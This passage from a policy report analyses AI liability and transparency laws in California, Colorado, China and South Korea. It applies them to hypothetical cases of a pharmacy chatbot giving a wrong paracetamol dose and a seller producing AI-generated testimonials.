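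The SAFE AI Act, still only a discussion draft, would also make developers liable. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the draft covers models' unintended actions against third parties. The father is a third party, but he was hurt by advice that his daughter chose to pass on to him. Lawmakers would need to decide whether a model's wrong answer to her counts as an action against him.

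### Provenance marking in California

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) makes providers partly responsible for what their customers do, but only for provenance marking. As originally passed, the act obliged providers to require in their licences that licensees keep the system's ability to add hidden marks to images, video and audio. If a provider learned that a licensee had disabled the marks, it had 96 hours to revoke the licence, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

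That arrangement lasted less than two months. It took effect on 2 August 2026, and on 30 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill called SB 1000 that replaced it immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the new procedure:

1. When a provider licenses its system, it tells the licensee about the licensee's duties under the Act.
2. If the provider knows that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice.
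3. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report which it did.
4. If the licensee doesn't report back, or reports that it did neither, the provider must tell California's attorney general.

A licensee now has up to a week (72 hours plus 96) after the provider discovers the problem to fix the system or stop. This gives it a chance to correct an honest mistake without losing its product. The attorney general also learns about licensees that refuse, which wouldn't happen if the provider only cancelled their licences.

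The Act doesn't require providers to monitor or investigate their licensees. This avoids much intrusive surveillance, and a provider can't watch a model running on someone else's computer. But it also lets a provider avoid dealing with violations by not looking for them.

SB 1000 also removed the threshold of a million monthly users, so a small builder can count as a provider if it produces a system available to the public in California. The enacted text sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation and counts each day as a separate violation (CalMatters, 2026). A small company that ignored the marking rule for 30 days could owe $150,000.

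The marking rule doesn't cover text, so it wouldn't improve the pharmacy's chatbot or apply to the herbal painkiller seller's written testimonials. It would apply to a video of an imaginary pharmacist praising the tablets. According to Morgan Lewis, from January 2027 websites that host AI systems may not knowingly offer systems that leave out the marks. This might make it harder for the seller to find an unmarked model, but it won't affect copies people have already downloaded.

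In its findings in SB 1000, the legislature calls tracing the origin of content "paramount to combating misinformation and disinformation" on subjects such as public health. That seems overstated, since a hidden mark shows that AI made a video but not whether the video is true. SB 1000 also dropped the requirement to offer users a visible label. Viewers will often depend on large online platforms to show them what the hidden marks contain, which the platforms must start doing in January.

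The AI marks are better suited to deepfake pornography, scams and political disinformation, the problems that open *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Even with these problems, a false video filmed with a camera would carry no mark, and some viewers might take the missing mark as a sign that the video was true.

Newsom signed several other AI laws the same day. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes one that requires developers of clinical decision tools to make a reasonable effort to reduce any bias they know about or could predict. This law places a duty on upstream companies, and a similar rule could cover known or predictable dose errors.

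### Blaming the machine

AB 316, another California law, stops companies from arguing that an AI system caused harm on its own. It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, which includes the model provider, the software supplier and the pharmacy chain. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) calls the law a "simple but powerful guardrail".

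Baker Botts, a law firm, more cautiously calls the ban "narrow but targeted". Under it, Air Canada couldn't have told a California court that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the German clinic couldn't have relied on its chatbot's autonomy. But a clause reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026) lets defendants keep their other arguments, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies. The clinic could still have argued that nobody could have foreseen the false titles, which was a large part of its original argument.

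The pharmacy chain could also blame the model provider, and the provider could blame the missing leaflet. The law doesn't settle this dispute or affect any defence based on a warning. Its main benefit is that a court can't reduce the father's compensation by assigning part of the blame to a chatbot, which can't pay. This protection is useful because jurors in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues were quite willing to blame the AI. Jurors could still shift that blame to the father or his daughter.

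### Colorado's second attempt

In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on "high-risk" AI systems. It was due to take effect in February 2026. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* explains that the state first postponed it to June and then replaced it. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the new law removes the earlier duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

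The new law covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences an important decision about someone, such as whether they get a job, a loan or medical care. It divides responsibilities between developers and deployers much as BSA's position paper recommends. Developers must tell deployers about intended uses, known limitations, types of training data and how to use the system appropriately. Deployers must notify consumers beforehand and explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days. They must also let people correct false personal data and ask for a human review.

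These duties address false information used in decisions more than false statements made by chatbots. If a system refused someone insurance because its data wrongly listed them as a smoker, they would have the right to correct the record. The daughter couldn't use that right to correct advice about paracetamol. The law also excludes certain natural-language tools, and telling her about a dose probably isn't a "consequential decision".

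Colorado's liability rules come closer to dividing a loss between a developer and a deployer than any court ruling on chatbots so far. 葉 (2026) explains in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* that the two share liability in proportion to fault when a system leads to unlawful discrimination under state law. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as intended. This protects a developer whose customer uses a marketing tool for hiring, but it also rewards developers for defining their products' intended uses narrowly.

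Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the law also voids contract clauses that would indemnify a company for its own discriminatory acts involving these systems. So a model provider couldn't make a Colorado builder pay for the provider's own discrimination. If the same rule applied to false output, it would weaken the part of OpenAI's standard agreement that requires the pharmacy chain to cover claims about its chatbot.

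Individuals can't sue under Colorado's new law itself. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, businesses will usually get 60 days to fix a problem first.

Colorado's replacement AI statute is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but a lawsuit by xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was on hold after xAI sued over the earlier Act in April. At the end of October, business groups were still asking the attorney general to reconsider his draft rules, which also deal with chatbots. Their complaints included the short time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo.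 AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

### China's rules for service providers

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services put most duties on the "service provider", meaning any organisation or person that uses generative AI to offer a service to the public. The definition expressly includes companies that offer the service through an API. In the pharmacy case, both the model provider and the chain could be service providers. The chain would also be the model provider's user, because a user can be a business.

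Service providers have the same responsibility for content as producers of online information. If they find unlawful content, they must stop generating it, remove it, correct the problem by measures such as retraining the model, and report it. They must also warn, restrict or cut off any user they find doing something illegal. Unlike California's marking law, these rules cover text.

The measures address false output more directly than most of the American laws. A draft from April 2023 would have required generated content to be true and accurate. The final version requires effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make content more accurate and reliable. A company can therefore give a false answer and still comply, which is consistent with the Hangzhou court's focus on whether the company had taken reasonable care. The measures also ban "false and harmful information", but they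 don't set an acceptable error rate or specify whether an innocent mistake about a dose counts.

Giving the model provider and the application builder the same duties avoids a gap in responsibility between them, but a builder such as a pharmacy can only block a bad answer and ask the provider to fix the model. To do much more, it would need the provider's test results or a list of known failures, and the measures don't give builders a general right to either.

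Registration makes the supply chain easier to see. Since 2024, China's internet regulator has required public AI apps to display the name and filing number of the registered model they use. The daughter wouldn't learn the single-dose limit from a filing number, but her father could more easily find out whom to complain to.

China's separate labelling rules, in force since September 2025, let a service provider pass one duty to its users. AI-generated content normally needs a visible label if it might confuse people. A provider can supply an unlabelled version at a user's request if their agreement makes the user responsible for labelling it, but the provider must keep a record of the request for at least six months. A painkiller seller, for example, could promise to label fifty AI-generated testimonials and not do it, but the authorities would have a record of who asked for the unlabelled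 versions.

### South Korea's two kinds of AI business

South Korea's AI Basic Act distinguishes between businesses that develop AI and businesses that use a developer's AI in their own products or services. It also defines users and "affected persons", people whose lives, safety or basic rights an AI product significantly affects. These definitions fit the companies and people in the pharmacy case better than the EU's do. The father is an "affected person", but the Act gives him no new right to compensation for his hospital stay.

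Any business that offers a generative AI product must tell users in advance that it uses AI, and must label the output. Realistic fake images, audio and video must carry a clear notice. For a pharmacy chatbot, the pharmacy chain would have these duties because it deals with the customers. As in Europe, the chain could meet them even if its chatbot told a customer that it was fine to take four tablets at once.

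The Act imposes more duties on businesses that offer "high-impact" AI, which includes certain medical devices and systems used in providing healthcare. These businesses must manage risks, protect users, arrange human supervision and keep records of these measures. They must also be able to explain the AI's results where technically feasible. A chatbot that only repeats leaflets might not qualify as high-impact, but one that calculates doses for individual patients probably would.

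Under the Act's enforcement decree, a business that uses a developer's high-impact AI counts as having met these duties if the developer has already met them and the business doesn't significantly change how the system works. This passes responsibility from the business to the developer, while most providers' contracts pass it from the provider to the business. The rule saves hundreds of pharmacies from repeating the same work and gives them a reason to choose a developer that has done it.

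It could also leave an important check undone, because the developer wouldn't know that the pharmacy's product page was missing the single-dose limit, and the pharmacy might think it no longer had to look. Whether uploading incomplete documents counts as a significant change will matter a lot to builders that ground their chatbots in documents. The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), so early enforcement is unlikely to deter a large provider.
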